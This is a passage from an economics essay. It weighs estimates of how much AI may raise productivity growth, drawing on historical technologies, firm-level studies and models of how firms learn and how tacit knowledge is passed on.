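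The measure of robot use causes a further problem, because Graetz and Michaels ranked industries by growth in robot use and worked with the ranks. This reduces the influence of errors in the data but magnifies tiny differences. In an earlier version of their re-analysis, Bekhtiar and colleagues calculate that an industry in the middle of the ranking had added only 0.087 more robots per million hours than one at the 5th percentile. An industry at the 95th percentile had added 7.8 more than the one in the middle. The two gaps are equal in the ranking, although one is about 90 times the other. The reaching-and-handling instrument also fails among manufacturers, where industries with more of this work tended to increase their robot use less.

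These corrections bring the robot estimate closer to the low forecasts for AI. Acemoglu's estimated GDP gain of 0.93% to 1.56% over ten years is about 0.09 to 0.16 percentage points a year, and labour productivity rises by the same amount if hours worked don't change. That is 40% to 65% of the corrected robot estimate, compared with between a quarter and a half of the original.

"A similar size" is also ambiguous. Industries that used robots made up just under a third of the economy. If AI gave every industry the boost that robots gave to that third, the original estimate would imply a little over one percentage point a year for AI instead of 0.36.

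### Electricity and the computer boom

Aghion and Bunel also used earlier technologies to estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade, compared with 0.68 points in their task-based estimate. The upper figure is the increase in Europe's labour productivity growth with electricity, from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–1932. The lower figure is the increase in the United States with computers, from 1.4% in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007. Either increase would more than double France's potential productivity growth, which is about 0.5% a year.

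The two methods agree more closely than they appear to, because the historical range is for labour productivity and the 0.68 figure is for TFP. In the OECD scenarios, labour productivity grows about 1.5 times as much as TFP. At that ratio, 0.68 points of TFP growth correspond to about one point of labour productivity growth, which is within the historical range.

Aghion and Bunel base their timing on electric power, which took roughly thirty years after its invention to affect productivity. Early electric factories kept the layout of a water mill, in which one central shaft drove all the machines and similar machines had to stand side by side. From the 1910s, small motors gave each machine its own power supply, so factories could arrange machines in whatever order suited the work, which led to the assembly line. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became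 prominent, and conclude that AI's gains should arrive in the next few years. But deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Counting from those dates would put the gains in the 2040s or 2050s, after the forecast decade ends.

The size of the gain depends just as much on which years the forecaster compares. Growth was lower after both booms than before them, at 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the United States. If the boom years are compared with the years after instead of the years before, the gain rises from 1.3 points to 1.7 for electricity and from 0.8 to 1.2 for computers. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, uses different dates and data in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group. He dates the computer boom to 1995–2004 and puts growth in those years at nearly 3% a year,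 about 1.5 points above the 2010s. Forecasts based on the computer boom can therefore range from 0.8 points to about 1.5.

Subtracting one period's growth from another's also means attributing the whole difference to one technology. Syverson reports that American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. Attributing that difference to AI would mean it already adds 0.7 percentage points a year, almost as much as Aghion and Bunel attribute to computers. Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because investment in AI was still small at the time. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the pandemic eased.

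An alternative, growth accounting, counts only the growth that economists can trace to the technology. It adds productivity gains in the industry that makes the equipment to the gains from giving workers more of that equipment. Graetz and Michaels cite two such results, O'Mahony and Timmer's on information and communication technology (labelled "computers" below) and Crafts's on steam. The totals in the last column assume that the annual rate applied throughout the period.

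| Technology | Place and period | Method | Added growth (points a year) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1850–1910 | Growth accounting | 0.35 | 23% |
| Electricity | Europe, 1921–1932 | Subtraction | 1.3 | 17% |
| Computers | US, 1996–2007 | Subtraction | 0.8 | 10% |
| Computers | US, 1995–2005 | Growth accounting | 1.0 | 10% |
| Computers | EU, 1995–2005 | Growth accounting | 0.6 | 6% |
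| Industrial robots | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Comparison of industries | 0.36 | 5% |

Steam and robots added almost the same amount each year, but steam did so for more than four times as long. The two growth-accounting rows for computers show that one technology can bring quite different gains in different places over the same decade.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

How long AI keeps raising growth depends on what kind of innovation it is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds, each named after an example. Light bulbs made work faster and safer, but they had only a level effect, because there was little more to gain once every workplace had them.

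The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, led to further innovations, such as new factory layouts, and each raised growth temporarily. Economists call this kind of invention a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, keeps improving and leads people to invent other things that use it. The compound microscope, by contrast, made research itself more productive. Such an invention can raise growth for much longer because it makes every later discovery easier.

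In the imaginary economy with 2% growth, AI's predicted effect depends heavily on which invention it is compared to. If AI is like the light bulb, it brings the single 10% gain from the earlier example. If it is like the microscope, it raises growth to 3% a year. If it is like the dynamo, two further waves of innovation might each add another 10% over the two decades after the first gain.

| Years from now | Without AI ($ million) | Light bulb | Dynamo | Microscope |
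|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 | 134 |
| 30 | 181 | 199 | 241 | 243 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 358 | 438 |

The forecasts for the dynamo and the microscope are still almost the same after thirty years, but far apart after fifty.

Baily and colleagues conclude from other evidence that generative AI is like both the dynamo and the microscope. Their clearest evidence is that the technology keeps improving. Through 2024, better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. When they wrote, there was weaker evidence that the technology had spread widely. A US Census survey found that about 9% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. A McKinsey survey found 72%, but it covered mostly large companies and counted use in any business function.

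They don't turn the classification into a growth figure, and they warn that generative AI may prove no more important than earlier advances in computing. Those advances are already part of the growth trend. An economy that grows by 2% a year without AI does so partly because other new technologies keep arriving, so AI has to be more useful than they usually are to raise growth above 2%.

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar classification to earlier technologies. It classes steam and electricity as general-purpose technologies that did not make research more productive. Hybrid corn, a method of breeding better varieties, made research more productive, but only in one field. Computers and deep learning are general-purpose technologies that also make research more productive, while industrial robots have neither property.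 If this classification is right, computers are the closest precedent for AI and robots are a poor one.

Bontadini and colleagues forecast that AI will add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, based on recent investment in software and other knowledge. They expect the gains to come sooner than they did with steam because an improvement in a larger industry raises national productivity more, as in Hulten's theorem. If the makers of steam engines accounted for 0.4% of GDP, a 10% improvement would have raised national productivity by 0.04%. Software production already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engines took about a century to reach, so the same improvement there would add 0.4%.

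### Written rules and learned ones

The robots in the 1993–2007 data did physical jobs, such as welding, cutting and assembling, that engineers had to specify in advance. AI can also learn from examples when nobody has written down the rules. Bontadini and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used moves and countermoves that programmers had entered with advice from grandmasters. A machine-learning system learns which moves are good from its training data.

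Talamàs (2026), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, classifies work by whether it is manual or cognitive and by whether people can codify it. Traditional robots do manual work that people can codify, and ordinary business software does cognitive work that people can codify. AI can do cognitive work that people cannot codify. Robots differ from AI in both respects, while business software differs only in the second, which is another reason to prefer computers as the precedent.

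At the courier firm, a traditional machine could sort parcels by postcode, because someone can write down which postcode belongs to which van. It could not learn from past deliveries how much extra time to allow on a wet Friday. The robot study contains no cases of machines taking over that kind of judgement, so it cannot measure the value of automating it, and 0.36 points is therefore a doubtful ceiling for AI.

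But the difference doesn't show that AI will add more. A welding robot repeats a movement that an engineer has already checked, whereas people often have to decide whether to trust what an AI system produces. Baily and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists found this difficult, so combining their judgement with AI's gave disappointing results. The contrast also applies only to older robots, because some newer ones learn from their surroundings.

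### Few precedents, chosen for their success

Baily and colleagues list 16 examples of general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet. Most are too old for reliable productivity figures, and the later ones overlap. Electricity, motor vehicles and mass production all began to have large effects in the early twentieth century, so the 1.3 points that Aghion and Bunel credit to electricity probably include some of the effect of the other two. The figure may also include some recovery from the First World War. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 for that reason, but rebuilding continued after 1920.

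A larger problem is that technologies get onto such lists because they turned out to matter. Suppose ten inventions once looked as promising as AI does now, and three went on to add one point a year while the other seven added nothing. A forecaster who looks only at the three successes would expect one point from the next such invention, but the average for all ten is 0.3. To correct for this, economists would need a list of technologies that people expected to transform the economy, whether or not they did, and none of these forecasts uses one.

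Extrapolating from the computer boom would have misled a forecaster in 2007. American productivity growth fell to 1.0% a year between 2008 and 2017, even though smartphones and social networks changed daily life. The financial crisis was probably part of the reason, but Aghion and Bunel also mention a few large technology companies, whose power discouraged new firms from entering the market. When the computer boom began, Google and Facebook did not exist and Amazon was tiny, whereas all three have been dominant since the start of the current wave of AI. By this argument, AI could add less to productivity growth than computers did, even if it is the better technology.

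Adoption may be much faster this time. In a 2024 survey that Baily and colleagues cite, 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. People can use it on computers they already own, while electric power needed new wiring and new motors. If AI brought the same total gain as computers did in the United States, about 10%, but in six years instead of twelve, it would add 1.6 percentage points a year instead of 0.8. But the long delay with electricity came largely from having to redesign factories, and firms may take just as long to redesign their work around AI. The cost of that redesign can lower measured productivity at first.

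### Reorganisation

Despite these problems, earlier technologies offer the only evidence of what happens once an economy has fully adjusted. An experiment in 1900 that replaced a factory's steam engine with an electric motor but kept the central shaft would have measured a saving in energy. A task-based estimate would have multiplied that saving by energy's share of costs and found a small gain. It would have left out the gains from the assembly line, which factories could not build until they removed the shaft.

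Growth figures for the 1920s include the effects of the assembly line, the new products that electricity made possible, and the movement of workers between industries, as well as the money firms wasted on failed ideas. Experiments with AI mostly resemble the one with the motor, since they give people a new tool for the job they already have. This is a good reason to expect more from AI than the savings in those experiments, provided that firms find something comparable to the assembly line. History is less helpful for predicting how they will find it, because few firms left usable records of how they made such decisions.

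Syverson writes that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and that no economy has seen the additional 5 to 10 points that some people predict for AI. An extra point a year for ten years raises output per hour by about 10%, and an extra 1.5 points a year for twenty years raises it by about 35%. At 1.5 points a year, the doubling that Beraja and Talamàs calculate would take 47 years. Steam is the only technology in the table with a run longer than 47 years, and it added less than a quarter of 1.5 points a year.

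## Measuring knowledge effects inside firms

Firm-level data can capture some of the reorganisation that single-task experiments leave out. Researchers have used these data to look for a rise in what firms know, because the largest estimates of AI's effect on output depend on it. Their results range from about one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year at American public companies to a 44% productivity loss in a small group of factories.

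### Telling knowledge from speed

Suppose the courier firm gives its drivers an AI route planner, and each driver then delivers 10% more parcels. The firm may have gained knowledge, or its drivers may be doing the same work with a faster tool. The parcel count is the same in both cases, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell which happened.

One test is to switch the planner off. If deliveries fall straight back to the old level, the drivers learned nothing from it. If they stay 6% above that level, more than half of the gain has become the drivers' own knowledge. But this test can miss organisation capital, which belongs to the firm and need not be held by any employee. A planner trained on twenty years of delivery records contains much of what the senior dispatcher knows, and the firm loses the use of that knowledge when it switches the planner off.

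How quickly new drivers improve also helps show whether a tool passes on experience. A planner that does so should help a driver in their first week far more than a driver in their tenth year, who already has that experience, while a faster parcel scanner should help both about equally.

A researcher can also compare returns across jobs. If AI works by adding to what the firm knows, the returns should be largest where employees use it to build routines for others to follow, such as a standard way of loading vans, and smaller where they only finish their own work sooner. Drivers who have never used the AI route planner may also benefit if they copy the routes of those who have.

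### Two experiments with employees

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents for a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant suggested replies during conversations, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Its developers had trained it on past conversations and designed it to favour replies like those the best agents gave.

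Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) cites this contrast in discussing why heavy investment in AI has not yet shown up in productivity figures. In an earlier version of the study, the average gain was 14%, which is the figure Acemoglu used, and the gain for new and low-skilled agents was 34%. In that version, agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

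Two further findings suggest that good practice spread. The weaker agents began to write more like the stronger ones. When technical faults took the assistant offline, agents who had already used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they had learned something and were not just copying its suggestions.

This is good evidence that AI can spread knowledge from some people to others, but weaker evidence that it created any, because the best agents barely improved. If all the agents had already been as good as the best, such an assistant would have helped them little. The company also had years of its own conversations to learn from. A new firm has no experienced agents to imitate, so it would need to get that knowledge elsewhere, for example from a software supplier that has worked with older firms.

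The researchers could not observe wages, total demand for labour or the skills of the people the company hired, as they acknowledge in a passage quoted in Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026). They suggest that firms might respond by hiring more beginners or by looking for more powerful systems that replace agents altogether.

Much of a firm's knowledge is knowing how to combine what its departments know. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help with this, using a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned 776 professionals to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People who worked alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Research staff without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial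 staff commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used AI.

At the courier firm, a dispatcher might similarly ask AI what the accountant would say about a new route. But the participants used a general language model, which Procter & Gamble's competitors could also buy. The experiment therefore shows that AI can replace some of a colleague's expertise, but not that it adds to knowledge only one firm has. The task also took a single day, which is too short to show whether people would keep what they had learned.

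### Organisation capital in job descriptions

Babina and colleagues looked for the same effect in whole companies' results. They measured a company's AI investment by its employment of people with AI skills. These skills ranged from machine learning to generative AI and agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. To measure organisation capital, they used workers' job descriptions to identify jobs that build it. Babina's *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* gives examples of such work, including redesigning business processes and creating systems that codify a company's own knowledge. The data cover American public companies over 15 years.

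Companies that increased their AI investment more became more productive between 2018 and 2024, but Babina and colleagues found no such relationship in the previous decade. Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that when the AI share of a company's workforce grew by one standard deviation more (a typical distance from the average company), its sales per worker grew by an additional 6.2 percentage points over the six years, or about 1.0 point a year. Its TFP grew by an additional 7.5 points, or about 1.2 points a year.

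TFP rarely rises more than labour productivity, because giving workers more equipment raises only labour productivity. If both figures use the same measure of output, the companies that invested most in AI must have increased their equipment per worker more slowly than others did. A productivity gain from knowledge would fit this pattern, since it counts as TFP.

The most direct test compares AI jobs that build organisation capital with AI jobs that don't. According to Long, 58% of AI jobs build it, compared with 31% of other jobs. Babina and colleagues found that the productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build organisation capital. This suggests that AI does more than speed up existing work. Otherwise, a specialist who automates invoices should raise productivity about as much as one who builds a system that colleagues will use for years. The gains took several years to build up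 and were especially large at companies that started with little organisation capital. In that respect, these companies resemble the new customer-support agents, who had the most to learn.

This evidence is suggestive, but a job description records what an employer wants a person to do, not what the person achieves. Companies that ask for reusable systems may also be better at planning. The timing is also puzzling, because about half of AI jobs already built organisation capital in 2010, rising to nearly two thirds in 2024, yet the productivity gains appeared only in the later years. Slow accumulation could explain part of the delay and better AI the rest, but the change in the mix of jobs seems too small to explain it alone.

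The main difficulty is that the companies chose how much to invest in AI. Babina and colleagues checked whether acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends, or shocks from the pandemic or within an industry could explain the result, and Long reports that none of them did. Results were similar with other measures of AI and productivity. But these checks might not rule out other causes, such as a new chief executive who hired AI specialists and cut waste in the same year.

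### Early losses in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found the opposite at first. With the US Census Bureau, they asked plant managers in 2021 whether they used AI for work such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and which technologies they used. Their main sample has about 28,500 plants. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly prediction software, machine vision and robots that learn. About 23% of American plants used AI.

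In their simplest comparison, McElheran and colleagues found that plants scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use produced about 10% more value. But plants that use AI also tend to be larger. When the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry, the difference fell to under 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. When they also accounted for management practices, workforce education and the amount of equipment, plants with more AI had 1.3% lower total factor productivity (TFP).

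Even these controls can miss differences between plants, so McElheran and colleagues also used an instrument. They asked managers what had prevented or delayed the use of AI, and compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise with plants whose managers did not. They assume that AI expertise affects whether a plant uses AI but is otherwise unrelated to the plant's productivity.

Plants that did not report this problem scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their value added was 0.064 lower in logarithms, or about 6%, for the same number of workers. If the small difference in AI use caused the whole productivity difference, a full standard deviation of AI would change productivity by:

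−0.064 ÷ 0.083 = −0.77 in logarithms, or a loss of about 54%

After allowing for equipment, the loss in TFP is 44%. McElheran and colleagues do not think a typical plant would lose this much. The estimate describes the about 3% of plants in the sample that use AI intensively only because they happen to have the expertise. These plants were less likely than average to keep digital records or to share a site with their firm's headquarters, so they were probably less ready for AI.

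Dividing by 0.083 also multiplies any error by twelve. If plants without the problem were 1% less productive for a reason unrelated to AI, the estimate would be wrong by about 12 log points. This could happen because well-run plants may be more aware of the expertise they lack. McElheran and colleagues tested for this among small-batch workshops and firms with a single plant, where the instrument did not predict AI use. They found no significant productivity difference there, as their assumption requires, but the margins of error are wide enough to include a 6% difference, so the test cannot rule out this source of error.

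Comparing firms with their own past gives a smaller loss. In a separate sample of about 55,000 manufacturers, productivity fell by 1.9% between 2012 and 2017 for each additional standard deviation of AI use. Over the next four years, labour productivity grew 0.3% more at the firms with more AI than at others, sales 0.5% more and employment 0.8% more. This matches a productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls while firms adapt to a technology and rises later, but the 0.3% gain offsets less than a fifth of the earlier loss. The later figures include only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues warn that these figures are probably too favourable.

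Part of such a dip can be an accounting effect, but these factories also had real difficulties. Plants with more AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer workers. Older plants also dropped useful management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets.

Those practices are a form of organisation capital. McElheran and colleagues describe an earlier study of a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to change how everybody did the job. If an AI system makes the decisions and the firm removes the whiteboard, the factory loses its way of learning from its workers. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' 68% TFP loss to abandoned practices, which account for a 32% loss. But percentage losses this large are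 not additive, and the share is closer to a third in logarithms.

According to the estimates for 2012 to 2017, manufacturers younger than about 13 years gained from AI and older ones lost. This lends some support to Beraja and Talamàs's argument, which depends on what young firms can learn. But the young manufacturers may have gained because they had fewer established routines to disrupt, rather than because AI gave them the knowledge of an older firm.

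There is also some evidence that knowledge spread within firms. Plants that did not use AI had about 40% higher labour productivity if other plants in the same firm used it more. The other plants may have shared what they learned. They may also have shifted orders to the plants without AI while installing the new systems, which would raise output there even if nobody learned anything.

### What executives report

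Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or by 2.25% in the United States. The American figure is about 0.75 percentage points a year, within the OECD's range of 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. But the average gain of 1.4% combines an expected 0.8% rise in output with an expected 0.7% fall in employment, so only about half of it would be additional output from these firms.

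| Source | Firms | Measure of AI | Productivity result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | US public companies, 2018–2024 | AI-skilled staff | 7.5 points more TFP growth over six years |
| McElheran and colleagues, with controls | US factories, 2021 | Managers' reports of use | TFP 1.3% lower |
| McElheran and colleagues, with the instrument | The most affected 3% of those factories | Managers' reports of use | TFP 44% lower |
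| McElheran and colleagues, change over time | US manufacturers, 2012–2017 | Firms' reports of use | Productivity 1.9% lower |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Four countries, past three years | Executives' reports of use | No effect at 89% of firms |

The first four results are for one standard deviation more AI, but that is a different amount of AI when it measures hiring than when it measures factory use. The studies also cover different technologies, since most of the factory data predate generative AI and the public-company data run to 2024. The gains at public companies took years to build up, so a study that stopped earlier might have missed them.

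The executives' answers are also compatible with a gain of one percentage point a year at some companies. If a firm's sales per employee usually rise or fall by 5% a year, its executives would hardly notice one point, and they can't observe how the firm would have done without AI. Although executives know their own businesses well, most of these had not yet seen an effect to extrapolate from when they made their forecasts.

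### Who adopts, and what counts as output

Firms that are already well run tend to adopt AI first. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that British firms with more organisation capital were more likely to use AI, and that the link was stronger for AI than for other technologies. Firms that were good at setting targets used AI more, and so did those that let people outside head office develop products. About 44% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with fewer than ten.

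A researcher who compares users with non-users will therefore credit AI with some of the benefits of good management. The British result also complicates the finding that AI helped most at companies with little organisation capital. If both hold generally, the firms with the most to gain are among the slowest to adopt, and estimates from early adopters may understate what AI could eventually do for the rest. But the slow firms may lack the management they need to benefit.

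Most of these studies measure output in money, so they cannot fully separate higher production from higher prices. Suppose the courier firm delivers 3,000 parcels a day at $5 each. If AI shows which customers would pay more and the average price rises to $5.50, revenue per driver rises by 10% even though the firm delivers the same number of parcels. Revenue can also miss a real gain. If AI lets every courier in the city deliver 10% more and competition cuts the price by 10%, revenue hardly changes although customers get more deliveries.

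Baslandze, McClure and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that AI's gains in labour productivity came mainly from higher revenue for a given amount of labour and capital. They linked these gains to innovation and demand, which can mean better products but also higher prices. Sparks, Meyer and colleagues, writing about the same survey, add that the measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. A firm's extra sales may also come from rivals, as *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) points out about an earlier study by Babina and other coauthors that measured AI investment from résumés.

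AI hiring is an imperfect measure of AI use because a firm can subscribe to an AI service without employing anyone who lists AI as a skill. A hiring measure would count such a firm as a non-user, yet Baslandze and colleagues conclude that most adoption involves renting AI rather than building up capital. The measure mainly identifies companies that build their own systems, which are also the most likely to be turning their knowledge into software. The results of Babina and colleagues may therefore be right for those companies but provide little evidence about firms that subscribe to AI services.

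Counting AI staff also treats them as interchangeable. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records to trace AI workers who moved among over 16,000 American companies. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in AI, had few layers of management and developed products through rapid experiments. Hiring from other firms brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that people from the experimental firms had tacit knowledge of how to fit AI to a particular business. Some of the gain that looks like new organisation capital at one company may therefore be knowledge that its recruits acquired elsewhere.

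### Separating AI from a good year

Economists have methods for separating the effect of a technology from the quality of the firms that choose it. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, combines several of them. One starts with a production function, which is an equation that relates a firm's output to what it uses:

y = βₗ·l + βₖ·k + ω + ε

Here y, l and k are the logarithms of value added, labour and capital, and each β measures how strongly output responds to that input. The term ω is productivity that the firm knows but the researcher cannot see, and ε is measurement error. A firm with high ω often hires more people and adopts AI, so a simple regression attributes some of ω to labour or to AI.

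The method estimates each firm's productivity, ω, from its purchases of materials. A courier firm that knows it will have a good year buys more fuel than expected from its vans and drivers alone, so its fuel purchases reflect its productivity. The researcher can then predict each firm's productivity from the previous year's figure and test whether firms more exposed to AI did better than predicted.

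For example, suppose a firm was 20% more productive than average before it adopted AI and is 22% more productive than average a year later. Comparing it with the average firm would put AI's contribution at 22 percentage points, while comparing its lead with the previous year's would put it at 2 points. But if such leads usually shrink by 15% a year, we would expect the firm's lead to have fallen to 17% without AI, so the best estimate of AI's contribution is 5 points.

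This still doesn't account for firms that adopted AI because they knew their business was about to improve. Agyekum therefore measures how much of each firm's payroll in 2019–2021 went to occupations whose tasks a language model can do, rather than whether the firm adopted AI. Firms could not have chosen their staff in those years in response to ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. However, this method assumes that firms with more of their payroll in these occupations would otherwise have followed the same path as other firms in their industry. A change in demand for digital services after the pandemic could make this assumption false.

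Agyekum has so far applied the method only to 20,000 simulated firms, so his results don't yet measure real returns to AI. The simulation does let him compare the method's estimates with known true values. The method estimated the response of output to labour at 0.58 and to capital at 0.34, compared with true values of 0.60 and 0.30. It also detected the diminishing returns he had built in. It estimated that each additional standard deviation of exposure raised labour productivity by about 1.4% among firms below the median and by 0.4% among those above it, compared with true figures of about 1.9% and 0.4%.

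The simulation is a fairly easy test of selection, because in one part of it even a simple before-and-after comparison of adopters with non-adopters gave a gain of 8.1%, close to the true 8.2%. Real adopters and non-adopters may differ much more. A common check for earlier differences in trend also gave false positives in 20% of trials instead of the intended 5%.

Diminishing returns would limit what anyone can conclude from the existing studies. If a first standard deviation of AI investment adds one point a year to a company's productivity growth, a second may add much less. Multiplying the result for public companies by the possible future growth in AI investment would then greatly overstate the productivity gain.

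### When beginners stop learning

The customer-support assistant helped beginners do their jobs, but AI can also do those jobs instead. Ide models what would happen to tacit knowledge if it did. In his model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Novices do routine work alongside experts and accept lower wages because they learn from them. They also have ideas of their own, and when they become experts, their skill equals that of the best expert they worked with or the quality of their own idea, whichever is higher.

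In this model, experts hire fewer novices when machines become cheaper, so the next generation has less knowledge to pass on. Firms automate too much because the people who would later benefit from the novices' training cannot pay for it today. If automation goes far enough, knowledge gradually erodes and growth stops.

Ide derives a formula for the loss in annual growth, in percentage points:

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

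Ide estimates that annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points if AI automates 5% of entry-level tasks, and by about 0.35 points if it automates 30%. Ide assumes that growth would otherwise be 2% a year and that 65% of growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge rather than from new ideas. The spread of skill among experts is set at 0.5, and each half of a career lasts 20 years.

These losses accumulate. Ide combines the smaller loss with a one-time productivity gain of 0.71%, from an earlier version of Acemoglu's estimate. The gain disappears within 15 years, and output in 2100 is 2.7% lower than it would have been without AI. With the larger loss and Aghion and Bunel's gain of about 7%, the gain lasts 20 years and output in 2100 is 14% lower.

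Ide calls this a rough calculation, not a forecast, and leaves out any help AI gives to innovation. The result depends heavily on x, which comes from research on international trade and the spread of knowledge rather than from data on AI. Because θ is 0.5, the formula squares x, so halving x to about 33% would reduce the larger loss from 0.35 points to about 0.08. The model also assumes that all entry-level tasks teach something useful, but a trainee loses nothing if AI takes over only the filing.

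Some early evidence suggests that firms are replacing beginners with AI, while other evidence suggests that AI helps beginners. Ide cites research in which employment of young workers in the most exposed American occupations fell by about 13% after generative AI arrived, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. In his model, tools that make novices more productive without replacing them avoid the problem and can support growth. AI advisers for experts, which he calls co-pilots, help people who did not learn enough early in their careers, but they also give novices less reason to learn, since novices can rely on an adviser later.

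Ide finds that even if firms later created new junior jobs and growth recovered after twenty years, the knowledge lost in the meantime would cancel the original productivity gain. None of the company studies could yet detect such a loss. Babina and colleagues found gains over periods of up to six years, but in Ide's model, a person who missed training in 2024 would have become an expert in the 2040s.

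## Modelling faster learning by firms

Studies of firms measure what AI has done at particular companies over a few years. Beraja and Talamàs instead calculate a doubling of output using a model of how firms open, grow and close.

The model builds on one that Hugo Hopenhayn published in 1992, in which firms of differing productivity keep opening and closing while the economy as a whole stays stable. In 2005, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe used a model of this type to estimate that American manufacturers' income from organisation capital is about 4% of value added. In 2014, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow calculated that manufacturing TFP would be 15% to 25% lower if American factories developed with age as Indian or Mexican factories do. Their result concerns how much firms learn, whereas Beraja and Talamàs keep that amount fixed and ask what would happen if firms learned the same things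 sooner.

### Knowledge, workers and output

In the March 2026 version of the model, a firm's output q depends on its organisation capital z and its number of workers n:

q = z^(1−ν) × n^ν

The span-of-control parameter ν lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly returns fall as one firm grows. Beraja and Talamàs use 0.75, so a firm that doubles its workforce without learning anything new produces 68% more (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68). At the courier firm, two dispatchers who know the city well can plan good routes for thirty drivers, but with sixty drivers they would have half as much time for each route.

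Every firm in the model pays the same wage, sells at the same price and hires until another worker would add no more revenue than the wage. A firm with three times the organisation capital therefore has three times the workers and three times the output. Nobody can observe organisation capital directly, so Beraja and Talamàs use a firm's size to measure its knowledge.

The number of firms matters too. If sixty drivers work for two equally knowledgeable courier firms instead of one, they deliver 19% more parcels (2^0.25 = 1.19), because each pair of dispatchers has only thirty routes to plan. For the whole economy, output is:

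Y = (M × z̄)^(1−ν) × N^ν

Here M is the number of firms, z̄ is their average organisation capital and N is the total number of workers, which stays fixed. Output can rise only if there are more firms or if the average firm knows more. The formula has no separate term for equipment, but Beraja and Talamàs explain in the February version that productivity can include equipment if firms use it in constant proportion to labour.

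### Opening, learning and closing

In Beraja and Talamàs's model, the same number of firms opens every year. How much each firm will know at every age and when it will close are set from the start, but its owners find out only as the years pass. Each year they compare what they expect to earn by continuing with what they could get by closing, and they close the firm when closing looks better. Unlike most models of this kind, theirs doesn't specify how knowledge grows or how owners revise their beliefs, so its result holds for many different accounts of how firms learn.

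They then choose an age at which a firm counts as mature. They assume that firms know more at that age than they did on average while young, and that a firm that will reach it is worth more at the start than one that will close first. Without the new technology, founders cannot tell whether their firm will reach maturity.

The hypothetical technology gives young firms, on average, the organisation capital they would otherwise have had on reaching maturity. Beraja and Talamàs mention products such as Glean, which makes past decisions searchable by collecting a company's emails, documents and code. With the technology, founders also know before they open whether a project would survive to maturity, and they avoid those that would not. As examples of this, Beraja and Talamàs mention Shopify's SimGym, which tests an online shop on simulated customers, and a study in which AI predicted the survival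 of start-ups better than venture capital analysts did.

### Why the firms that open must close when they would have anyway

To study the know-how on its own, an economist would have to guess what owners would decide, such as when to close a firm. Suppose AI gave a new courier firm a veteran dispatcher's judgement, and that without AI the firm would have closed after three years. With better routes from the first week, it might last five years or thirty. The economist could not tell which from present-day records, because they contain no firms like this one.

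Screening removes the problem, because this firm never opens. The firms that do open would have reached maturity anyway, and knowing more in their early years gives them no reason to close sooner. Once mature, they know and believe what they would have without the technology. They therefore last as long as today's mature firms, and the Census records are enough to calculate that lifespan.

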